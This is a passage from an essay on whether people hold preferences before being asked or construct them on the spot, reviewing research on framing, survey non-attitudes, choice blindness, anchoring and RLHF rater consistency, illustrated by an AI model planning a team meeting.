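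Johnson and colleagues tested this on the endowment effect. In the standard experiment, some people receive a coffee mug and name the price at which they would sell it, while others choose between the mug and various sums of money. Sellers typically ask for at least twice as much as the mug is worth to choosers. The usual explanation is that giving up a mug feels like a loss. The researchers had participants record their thoughts as they decided. Sellers tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, and choosers of reasons to take the money.

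That alone could just mean that people who already valued the mug thought of its merits sooner. To test this, the researchers told some participants to list their reasons in the order natural to their role and others to list them in reverse. In that second group, sellers began with the case for the money and choosers with the case for the mug. Reversing the order eliminated the gap in value. Changing which reasons people considered first also created a similar gap among people who did not own a mug.

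Weber and colleagues applied the theory to patience in the same year. People demand more to delay a gift certificate than they will give up to get it sooner, and the order in which they consider the reasons for having it now or later helps explain the difference.

Query theory would explain the reporters question, since an earlier question can determine which considerations people retrieve first. It might also explain part of the default effect, if people start with reasons to keep what they will get anyway. It explains less of the disease problem, where the programmes are described in full and people hardly need to search their memory. The theory implies that the manager could decide differently if asked "What would be good about staying overnight?" before "What would be bad about it?" rather than after.

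### How long a shift lasts

Choosing between two options can change how people rate the options' features, even when the wording and order stay the same. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate aspects of a job, such as a private office or a long commute. The students then chose between two job offers made up of those aspects and rated the aspects again. Their ratings shifted in favour of the job they had chosen, and the average importance they gave to its drawbacks fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8.

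A week later, the desirability ratings for each aspect had returned roughly to where they began. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices, which divided them into four groups according to the job they picked. In three of the groups, the ratings were back near their starting point within about 15 minutes.

The samples were small and nobody got a job. The students also leaned towards their eventual choice from the start, so the process exaggerated an existing preference rather than reversing it. Still, the result suggests a risk for an assistant that learns from past bookings. If it asks the manager how much facilities matter just after she has picked the well-equipped venue, it may record a weight that no longer applies when she books another meeting.

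### When it is reasonable to change the answer

In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) object to treating all these shifts as mistakes. They accept that people often construct preferences, but argue that the wording, the default and the list of options usually carry information, and that ignoring it would be irrational for someone who knows little about the options. In their view, the right test is whether the change in people's preferences matches a reasonable change in their beliefs.

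Wording can affect answers partly because listeners draw inferences from it. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener can infer something about the cup's history. Similarly, speakers tend to describe a treatment by its survival rate when the treatment does better than the usual one. Leong and colleagues showed in 2017 that preventing these inferences weakened the effect of the wording.

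Defaults work in much the same way. McKenzie and colleagues found in 2006 that people who favoured organ donation were more likely to make it the default when they imagined setting the policy. Other participants correctly took the default as a sign of what the policymakers thought. A third of the students in the research were unsure whether they were willing to donate, so many of them had reason to look for advice.

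The list of options can also give people information. In 2014, Sher and McKenzie asked students to set salaries for programmers who had written either 10 or 70 programs in an invented language. Students who saw only one candidate had no idea whether 70 was a lot, and guessed from the number they saw. The researchers then gave these guesses to other students as background information, which was enough to reproduce the salary difference between seeing one candidate and seeing both.

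Prelec and colleagues ran a similar test of the decoy and compromise effects in 1997. They asked people how their tastes compared with other consumers' and how good each product seemed relative to the market, then used the answers to calculate how much a third product should change a reasonable person's choice. When the participants chose a week later, the effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but inference accounted for most of them.

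The argument is strongest for unfamiliar products and for settings where somebody chose the wording or the default for a reason. It explains the disease problem less well, because that problem states the outcomes of both programmes. David Mandel proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give the two versions different meanings. In his experiment, adding the word "exactly" reduced the gap from 32 points to 16, though the reduction was not statistically significant. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn also used "exactly" in class, and found that 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people and 25% when it was described as letting 400 die. Mandel disputed the replication.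 Ambiguity about the numbers does not seem to be the main cause of the gap, though people may still hear "saved" as a hint that the speaker favours that programme.

Information explains even less of the change in answers when people already know everything relevant. The shopper with the $5 discount knows both prices and the length of the trip. An instruction to think about the money first gives people no information about a coffee mug, and the players in the Las Vegas casino knew the odds and payoffs of both bets.

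McKenzie and colleagues' reply defends people's rationality without showing that they had a preference before anyone asked. If the manager concludes from the assistant's suggestion that the hotel by the lake must be good value, and decides to book it, she has behaved sensibly, but she formed that preference during the conversation.

Whether the inference is sound depends on why the assistant suggested the hotel. She is right to give the suggestion some weight if the assistant had compared forty venues, but not if the hotel simply came first in a database, because then the assistant had no grounds for recommending it.

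## How can a held preference be told from an answer made up on the spot?

"Yes, let's stay overnight" sounds the same whether the manager decided weeks ago or in the last ten seconds, and she may be equally sincere either way. To find out, the assistant would have to ask again, ask differently, or see what she does. Political scientists have made such comparisons since the 1950s, when they began interviewing the same voters several times and saw how often their answers changed.

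### Opinions that people did not hold

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, American researchers put the same policy questions to the same people. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. The political scientist Philip Converse, who analysed the interviews in 1964, concluded that many people had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

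Converse also found that people's answers in 1956 predicted their 1960 answers just as accurately as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have been less accurate. He explained this by dividing people into a group with fixed opinions and a group who answered at random each time. If *s* is the share with fixed opinions, and half of the others repeat their answer by luck, then the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. For that to equal 13 in 20, *s* must be 30%.

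This all-or-nothing picture almost perfectly fitted the question of whether government should leave matters such as housing and electricity to private companies, but it fitted the other questions less well. People who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much steadier answers about it, so badly written questions were probably not the main cause of the instability.

Surveys about laws that do not exist show more directly that people sometimes make up answers on the spot. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans whether they agreed with repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had invented. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

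Answers about made-up issues can still draw on real attitudes. Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith asked the British public about such issues and reported in 2010 that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to offer a view. They concluded that respondents work out what the question is probably about and answer that. Someone asked about the fictitious Public Affairs Act, for example, may distrust government programmes in general, and her answer may express that distrust accurately.

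### A mix of considerations

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) based a general account of survey answers on this kind of improvisation. They looked at Americans who answered the same two questions, on relations with Russia and on government services, in January and June 1980. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance.

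Zaller and Feldman argue that most people do not have a ready-made opinion as specific as a survey question demands. People have a mix of considerations, or reasons for favouring one side or the other, and they answer from whichever come to mind. Zaller and Feldman give the example of Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether government should guarantee people an income. Sartori thought that most rich people did not deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. He could not decide because he could not settle how much weight to give each thought.

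Zaller and Feldman use Sartori to criticise both existing explanations of unstable answers. Converse's followers would have to say that Sartori has no opinion, when he has several. Other researchers, including Christopher Achen, had argued since the 1970s that people have stable attitudes but make errors when they translate them into the vague language of surveys. On that view, Sartori has a true attitude that Hochschild failed to measure. Zaller and Feldman object that this "error" typically makes up half or more of the variation in people's answers, and that nobody had explained what it consisted of.

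Zaller later criticised his own book-length version of the theory for overlooking attitudes that are harder to shape, some of which people may be unable to put into words in a survey. Someone who improvises an answer may therefore still hold a firm attitude that the question did not bring out.

### What repeated asking can recover

The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Suppose that positive numbers favour an overnight stay and negative numbers oppose it. On the fixed-preference model, the manager has a preference *P*, and her answer on occasion *t* is:

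answer(*t*) = *P* + *e*(*t*)

Here *e*(*t*) is a random error that averages zero and does not depend on how the assistant asks. If the errors are independent and a single answer is typically off by σ, the average of *n* answers is typically off by σ/√*n*, so it converges on her preference *P* as the assistant keeps asking. With σ at 4 points, the average of 16 answers is typically within about 1 point of *P*.

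On the considerations model, she has several reasons with values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and question *q* gives each of them a weight *w*ᵢ(*q*), with the weights adding up to 1. Her average answer to that question is:

*m*(*q*) = *w*₁(*q*)*v*₁ + *w*₂(*q*)*v*₂ + …

Her answers still vary around this average, because different reasons come to mind on different days. But the average itself belongs to the question as well as to her. With invented numbers:

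| Consideration | Value | Weight after "Would an evening together help the team?" | Weight after "Can everyone get away, and can we afford it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time together | +8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Colleagues with small children | −6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cost | −4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average answer | | +2.8 | −2.4 |

Asking about the evening a thousand times gives the assistant a very precise estimate of 2.8. Mixing the questions doesn't help either, because the average depends on what share of them are about the evening. If three in four are, the average is +1.5 and she seems to want to stay. If only one in four is, the average is −1.1 and she seems to want everyone to go home.

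Repeating one question cannot show which model is right. The fixed-preference model predicts that answers from any two interviews correlate equally well, however far apart the interviews are, because the preference stays the same and the errors are unrelated. This pattern led Converse to divide people into those with steady opinions and those who answer at random. The considerations model predicts the same pattern, as long as the question and the person's stock of reasons stay the same. The models make different predictions when the question changes. If every fair way of asking gave a clearly positive average, the assistant could treat the overnight stay as settled, whichever model was true.

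### Testing people who rate AI outputs

This problem matters in practice to the many language model developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's responses. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high predicted scores. If raters had no preference between two responses, the reward model learns from whatever else led them to choose one.

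Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before they combine ratings. A genuine preference, in their view, should be stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fit the person's related attitudes, and predict what they choose. They also check whether reversing the order of two responses changes the verdict. An assistant could run similar checks on its principal, though a settled preference can fail any of them:

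| Test | What the assistant compares | Why a settled preference might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Answers to the same question on different days | She answered carelessly once, or changed her mind for a good reason |
| Wording | Answers to equivalent questions | She took them to mean different things |
| Order | Answers with the options reversed | She skimmed the list and took the first acceptable one |
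| Behaviour | Her answer and what she later does | The venue she wanted was full |

When an AI acts for someone, behaviour is a less independent check on their preferences than it seems. If the manager says "the hotel" and the assistant books the hotel, the booking follows from her answer and adds no evidence that she held the preference before she was asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two existing collections of ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone scored an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions to an exchange in which the user writes "Hello" and the AI greets them and offers help. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. They attributed another 32% to constructed preferences, as when a rater gave 87 and then 54 to an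 AI's neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

These percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed. The scores alone did not separate the two types either. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine a plausible preference about the content. This is reasonable for "Hello", but it depends on their judgement.

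In the other collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Most answers were consistent across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. Raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

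### What filtering out inconsistent raters changed

In *Position*, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases and shifted average ratings by about 13 points. If the inconsistency were ordinary random error, removing it should not push the average in one direction.

The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. To count flipped verdicts, the researchers compared simulated panels of five raters with panels drawn from everyone. Verdicts flipped for 17 requests when they used only consistent raters, but also for 11 when they used only inconsistent ones. Some of the flips therefore come from polling a different set of people,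 regardless of how consistent those people are.

The measure of inconsistency is also weaker than its name suggests. It compares how much a person's ratings vary among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much their ratings vary overall. It does not test whether they give the same answer when asked the same thing twice. Someone who separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme will look less consistent than someone who rates them all as very harmful. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

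All these results could also be explained by raters not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with content and wording. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. That counts against a simple division into good and bad raters, but not against the lapses of attention that anyone can have after rating many items.

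### When the new question is a different question

A researcher can also change only the question and see whether people's answers change too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths. A path that picks up a coin may have scored more so far than one that heads straight for the goal, even though heading for the goal is the better decision.

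Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", another nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and another nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards paths that had earned more so far, while the question about decision-making had no significant effect. In a follow-up where some of the vehicle's moves were random, a question meant to direct people towards one criterion significantly shifted their answers towards another.

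With nine people per group, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it is more useful as a warning against misreading such an effect. All the participants had learned the same scoring rules, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that the question changed how people applied these underlying values, not the values themselves. The questions also differed in meaning. Someone can say that one path has the better immediate outcome and the other shows better decision-making without contradicting herself. The wording test is fair only if the person would agree, on reflection, that the two questions mean the same thing.

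### Choice blindness

Another test is to tell people that they chose something they didn't. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure that Johansson and Hall named "choice blindness". They often gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. One man praised the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. When Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions in 2012, people noticed more often but still missed many reversals.

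*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the method to RLHF. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each. For four of the pairs, the next page labeled the rejected response as their selection and asked them to justify the choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, justified the rejected response by praising a detail that only that response contained.

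This looks like evidence that people had no preference between the responses. But someone can prefer one of two paragraphs and forget a minute later which it was, or trust the page too much to check. The justifications help to separate these possibilities:

| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself, which the participant reported | 9% |
| The response the participant had originally chosen | 34.5% |
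| The swapped response on the page | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

In over a third of cases, people still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They seem to have remembered something of what they liked and paid little attention to the text in front of them. The 21% are the clearest cases of people making up a reason for the wrong response. Even these cases show that people made up the reason on the spot, but not necessarily the original choice. Language models sorted the justifications and someone checked the results by hand, but the boundary between the categories is a matter of judgement.

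Some participants also noticed more than they reported. Nine never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu cites a 2025 experiment in which pupil measurements suggested that people sometimes detect swaps without reporting them. Wu considers this immaterial to developers, who record clicks rather than pupil measurements, but it matters a great deal to someone asking whether a preference existed.

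Asking people to choose again from the same pairs, without a swap, would be a better test. If they usually picked the same response, they had a preference but failed to monitor it, whereas picking at random would mean they had little preference to monitor. Wu lists repeat testing as future work. The 91% does not estimate how many labels in real training data are wrong, since rating platforms do not secretly swap people's choices.

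Wu separately simulated wrong labels by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a large training set. Swapping about 16% of the labels for one reward model and 33% for another halved the average difference between the scores for good and bad responses. The standard accuracy measure hardly changed, falling by less than one percentage point in the smaller model when 10% of the labels were swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs hardest to tell apart did far more damage than swapping the easiest 30%. So if made-up answers cluster on close decisions, as seems likely, they could damage a reward model without developers seeing much sign of it in their usual checks.

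### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

An undetected swap can have lasting effects. Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had accepted the wrong face tended to favour it in later choices. Someone who tested those people only afterwards would have found a stable preference that predicted their behaviour, and could not have known that the swap had produced it.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a more general version of this problem in 2003. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six goods at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each, knowing they might really have to buy. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Yet over 95%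 offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one.

The three researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An arbitrary number influences people's first valuation, and they then keep later valuations in sensible proportion to it. In another of their experiments, students said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They consistently asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but how much they asked for overall depended on whether the experimenter had first mentioned 10 cents or 50 cents.

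A student who had settled on $56 for the keyboard could pass every consistency test. She might give the same figure next week, rank the keyboard above the trackball however the question was worded, and buy it at $50. Her answers would agree because they all came from the same starting number.

Later researchers have found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported very weak effects for ordinary goods in 2012 and none for simple lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Oscar Bergman and colleagues did reproduce the effect on prices in 2010, though it was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. It now seems unlikely that a random number usually triples what people will pay for a familiar product.

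The weaker results reduce the practical worry, but the tests still can't reliably tell a held preference from an answer made up on the spot. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec could detect the influence of the starting number because different students had different numbers. An assistant with only one manager can't make that comparison. Once it has mentioned £95 a head, it can ask about her budget repeatedly, but it can't find out what she would have said if the first figure had been £60.

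## What stays stable when the answers change?

The students who priced a keyboard after writing down part of their social security number gave very different prices, but nearly all of them valued it above the trackball. Some of their preferences, then, didn't depend on the arbitrary number. If the same is true of the manager, the assistant can learn her stable preferences by asking, even if her exact answers depend on the question.

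In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a continuum of views about what people bring to a question. At one end, people hold articulated values, meaning they have already worked out a preference for almost any specific question and only have to recall it. At the other end, they hold only a few general and lasting basic values, such as security or fairness, and must derive anything more specific when asked. In between, people hold partial perspectives. They have thought a matter through from some angles, and those views are stable as far as they go, but a question may involve angles they have never considered. The manager may have made many long train journeys and know exactly what she thinks of them, but never have considered what a night away means for a colleague with a baby.

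| | Articulated values | Partial perspectives | Basic values |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the wording changes | Answers agree, apart from random error | Answers shift when the new wording brings in another angle | Answers follow whatever the wording brings to mind |
| Where this is plausible | Familiar, repeated choices with feedback | Matters the person knows from one side | Novel choices with many consequences |
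| What goes wrong if the elicitor assumes it mistakenly | An improvised answer passes for an exact report | One angle passes for the whole view | Unneeded help may talk someone out of a view they held |

Fischhoff thought people are more likely to have articulated values when they know the subject first-hand, have had reason to think about it, and face few conflicting consequences. The manager's usual coffee order meets all these conditions, while a two-day meeting she arranges once a year meets few of them.

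### Two ways to respond when context matters

Schwarz (1994), in *Cognition, Communication, and Survey Measurement*, explains why the two ends of the continuum lead to opposite conclusions about the experiments on wording and order. Researchers who assume articulated values conclude that the method is faulty and that they should revise it until context stops affecting the answers. Those who assume basic values expect context to matter, and think their job is to help people construct a meaningful preference, for instance by pointing out relevant information.

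Schwarz was writing about contingent valuation, in which people say what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as an unpolluted coastline. The method was bitterly disputed after researchers used it to assess damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, and Exxon sponsored much of the research that questioned its validity. Respondents usually have no experience of what they are valuing, which may be an imagined environmental change, so they cannot have a price stored in memory. Fully developed surveys therefore describe the thing being valued at length, but many of the critics' experiments described it in fewer than ten words. Such short descriptions are enough to call up an existing attitude but leave it unclear exactly what people are valuing.

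Opinion polls and contingent valuation surveys can go wrong in opposite ways. A pollster wants to know what people who have never seen the questionnaire think, so any idea the questionnaire gives respondents can distort the result. In contingent valuation, respondents are supposed to rely on the description, and those who bring in other ideas may be valuing something else. An assistant may have to avoid both problems in one conversation. It should keep its own figures out of the question when it asks what the manager normally spends, but to ask about a farmhouse she has never seen, it has to describe the place, and its description will influence her answer.

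Schwarz also suggests why some answers change more than others. Some thoughts come to mind whenever a person considers a subject, and others only because an earlier question raised them. The larger the share of these temporary thoughts, the more context affects the answer. A manager who always thinks of the budget first will do so whatever the assistant asks, but her view of the evening programme may depend on the last message she read.

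People can also change their answers because they understand the question differently. Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale starting at "not at all successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves below the midpoint, compared with 13% when it ran from −5 to +5. People took a bottom score of −5 to mean outright failure, but a bottom score of 0 to mean only a lack of outstanding achievements.

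### How an elicitor shapes labile values

Fischhoff had described the basic-values end of the continuum in 1980 with Slovic and Lichtenstein, who ran the casino experiment on preference reversals. Their chapter, *Knowing What You Want*, questions the belief that elicitation methods convey a person's feelings without distorting them. They argued that when people face unfamiliar and complicated issues, the values they express may be labile, or easily changed.

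The three psychologists listed ways in which an elicitor can shape such values. The elicitor defines the issue by deciding which options and consequences count and what to call them. They can control the person's perspective by making one consideration more salient or by choosing when to ask. They can also influence confidence in the answers by making them look more coherent than they were. And they can change the person by undermining a perspective the person had, deepening it, or giving them a new one.

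An assistant could do all of this while booking a venue. It defines the issue when it lists hotels but leaves out day venues. It controls the manager's perspective when it asks about the evening on the afternoon her childcare falls through. If it writes back, "So your priority is a quiet place near the station", she may come to believe that her three offhand replies reflected a policy she already had.

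*Measuring Labile Values*, a report on the same work, warns that an elicitor can induce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgements. For example, an assistant that always mentions cost first would introduce a systematic error that repeating the question would not remove. The psychologists thought there might be no substitute for a back-and-forth in which the elicitor admits to helping create the values, though they did not expect even great care to remove every inconsistency.

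A quarter of a century later, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, kept the central claim that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they infer specific preferences from more basic values, using cues from a world that "might be indifferent, helpful, or manipulative." On this account, the basic values should stay the same when the answers change.

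### Are basic values stable?

People can feel strongly about something without having a figure for it, as Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued about nature in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993). The best-known attempt to measure such general concerns is by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (not Norbert Schwarz). His questionnaires cover ten basic values, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence towards people one knows.

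Longitudinal studies give these questionnaires to the same people years apart. Taciano Milfont and colleagues studied adults in New Zealand over three years, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues studied young Italians over eight. Both teams found considerable stability. People who cared more than others about security at the start generally still did at the end.

Studies in this area usually measure stability by the correlation between people's first and second scores. Even a correlation of 0.7 would leave about half of the variation in the later scores unpredicted, because the share predicted is the square of the correlation, 0.49. The correlation also compares people with one another, so it would stay at 1 if everyone came to care more about security by the same amount. And researchers ask the same questions each time, which should make even improvised answers look steady. The studies are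 therefore good evidence that people differ in lasting ways, but weaker evidence that a person's values would look the same if someone asked about them differently.

### Do preferences settle with experience?

Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to make preference reversals disappear, argued in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need to discover them. Their first choices in an unfamiliar setting are partly impulsive, but with practice, feedback and real incentives, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along. The market experiments on reversals neither confirmed nor ruled out Plott's discovered preference hypothesis.

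Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, observed preferences becoming stable. To test preferences about something unfamiliar, they had 84 students listen to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and how many points they earned, which were worth money. Some students began by reading descriptions of the noises and others by hearing them. A further group made 20 easy choices, in which the two noises were identical but one earned fewer points, and another made 20 hard choices with real trade-offs. Everyone then chose between all 45 pairings of ten new noises and rated the ten.

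Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student chose the noise that the student later rated lower. Among students who had begun by hearing the noises, violations fell from 35% of choices in the first block to 21% in the last. Every group improved significantly except the one that had practised on hard choices, and Hoeffler and Ariely interpret this exception as a sign that the group's preferences had settled early. But total violations did not differ significantly between the groups they compared, so the evidence for an advantage from hard practice is weaker than the evidence for general improvement.

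The students who had practised on easy choices were significantly surer of their preferences than those who had practised on hard ones. An assistant that shows the manager one good hotel beside several obviously worse ones could likewise make her confident of a preference she has barely tested.

Even the general improvement could have another explanation, because Hoeffler and Ariely used the final ratings as the standard of consistency. If a student's preferences had drifted aimlessly throughout the session, the last choices would still have been closest to the final ratings because less time had passed between them. The same doubt applies to their experiment with microwave ovens, in which 39 students made 12 choices from sets of three. The share of choices that contradicted the final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Someone choosing at random would contradict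 them about two thirds of the time. The students had become faster and more confident about how much price, capacity and power mattered to them, but were still far from having a fixed ranking of microwaves.

A preference that settles with experience may have been discovered or built. If people discover their preferences, they should end up with the ones they always had, wherever they start. If experience builds preferences, the starting point could have a permanent effect, as the accepted wrong face seems to have had in the choice blindness research. An experiment that follows one group through the same practice cannot distinguish these possibilities. Hoeffler and Ariely mention beer, which most people dislike at first. Drinkers who move from light beers to bitter ones are changing what they like, and it would be odd to say they had preferred bitter beer since their first sip.

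In 2008, Itamar Simonson, who had discovered the compromise effect, defended the idea that people have existing preferences. He argued that researchers had concentrated on how context tips close choices and had neglected inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like certain things that may lie dormant until a person encounters them. For example, someone can like a new kind of device on first using it, and an experimenter's wording doesn't explain why. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that constructed preferences can also be stable, because a person who builds a preference each time from the same memories and concerns may well reach the same one. They also found it unclear what counts as an inherent preference.

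Simonson is surely right that people are more disposed to like some things than others. But inherent preferences of the kind he describes give little support to the advice to just ask. The manager may be disposed to love the farmhouse, but neither she nor the assistant can find that out by asking before she walks into it.

### Objectives that people leave out

If people derive specific preferences from more basic concerns, it matters whether they can call those concerns to mind. Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested this in *Generating Objectives* (2008) with decisions that their participants knew well. Business students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. They then ticked the objectives on a master list that were relevant to them and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

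The 62 students in the first study ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had thought of only 6.0 of them. When the students ranked their ten most important objectives, they had left out four of the ten, and 71% of students had missed at least one of their top five. A second study, of 70 students, put a week between listing and ranking so that they would be less likely to remember which objectives were their own. This time 35% had not listed the objective they ranked first.

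More time to think did not solve the problem. In a third study, 28 students who were looking for a summer internship spent a week considering their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they came up with 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had thought of at 7.4 and the ones they missed at 6.8. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), the same researchers identified two causes. People do not think broadly enough about which kinds of objective could matter, or deeply enough within each kind.

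The master list may have put the extra objectives into people's heads, since most plausible aims sound worth having once somebody mentions them. Bond and colleagues checked for this in the internship study by adding an aim that nobody had listed or ticked, mentoring other employees. Students rated it only 2.9, so they were not approving of everything. Another added aim, better communication skills, scored 4.7 although only five students had ticked it. The missed objectives scored higher than both, which suggests that many of them reflected real concerns. Still, a high rating given after reading the list cannot prove that the student had the concern before.

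Schwarz offers a different reason for some of the gaps. In conversation, people leave out what goes without saying. Hardly anyone asked what they have done today mentions taking a shower, but most will tick it if it appears on a list. A student might similarly omit "is enjoyable to do" from a list of internship objectives because it seems obvious. The instruction to list everything relevant should have reduced this tendency, but probably did not remove it. A manager who does not mention step-free access to an assistant may likewise have forgotten it or may think it obvious, so the assistant cannot infer that she doesn't care about it.

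People may also hold the values themselves less firmly than their steady ratings suggest. Greg Maio and James Olson reported in 1998 that asking people to give reasons for a value could change how important they said it was. They proposed that many values are truisms, so widely shared that people seldom have to defend them and have few arguments ready. In an interview, *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio recalls that he first became interested in values as a more abstract kind of attitude, such as an attitude towards helping others or freedom rather than brushing one's teeth. If values are attitudes of this sort, we can't assume that questioning leaves them unchanged. An assistant that asks "Why does fairness matter to you here?" might change the weight it was trying to measure.

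### How much a value rules out

Suppose, then, that the manager's values are as stable as the longitudinal studies suggest. She has cared for years about fairness to colleagues with small children, then about the company's money, then about the team spending time together, in that order. She has never attached numbers to them. The assistant finds three possibilities, with invented scores out of 10:

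| Option | Fairness | Money | Time together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room in town, everyone goes home | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Hotel, staying overnight is optional | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Remote lodge, everyone stays | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The order of her values is enough to settle some comparisons. Any set of weights that respects the order is a mixture of three extreme cases: all the weight on fairness, half each on fairness and money, or a third on each of the three values. An option that beats another in all three cases therefore beats it under any weights that respect the order. The room in town beats the lodge by 8 to 2 on fairness alone, by 16 to 5 on fairness and money together, and by 19 to 15 on all three values. The hotel also beats the lodge in every case. The assistant can drop the lodge without knowing her exact weights.

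It cannot choose between the other two in this way. The room in town scores higher on fairness, and on fairness and money combined, but the hotel scores higher on all three values combined, by 21 to 19. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the room wins by 7.5 to 6.6. If the three values count almost equally, the hotel wins by about 7.0 to 6.3. Both sets of weights fit the values she has held for years, so if a question shifts her from one set to the other, her answer changes without contradicting anything she believes.

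Whether she avoids the lodge also depends on her remembering what she cares about. If she forgets fairness, as many of the business students forgot important objectives, and gives equal weight to money and to time together, the lodge beats the room in town by 6.5 to 5.5. Reminding her about colleagues with children would then make her answer more accurate than any change in wording would.

The scores depend on an assumption about what fairness requires. An optional stay scores nearly as well on fairness as no stay, because parents can go home. The manager could equally decide that it is unfair to hold the best conversations over a dinner that parents have to miss. She may have been committed to fairness all her working life without deciding which of these it means.

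## What does a person intend before being asked?

The manager's intention to hold the meeting commits her to doing something next month, while her concern for fairness does not. She still hasn't decided most of the arrangements. Philosophers of action have explained how someone can be firmly committed to an end without having settled the means, and their distinctions help show which unspoken details she intended all along.

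### Plans with gaps

The best-known account comes from Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as elements of partial plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, Bratman identifies the commitment in an intention by its role in a person's life. The intention controls what she does when the time comes, she tends not to reconsider it, and she reasons about how to carry it out. Her plan fixes an end and perhaps a few steps, and she fills in the rest as circumstances change.

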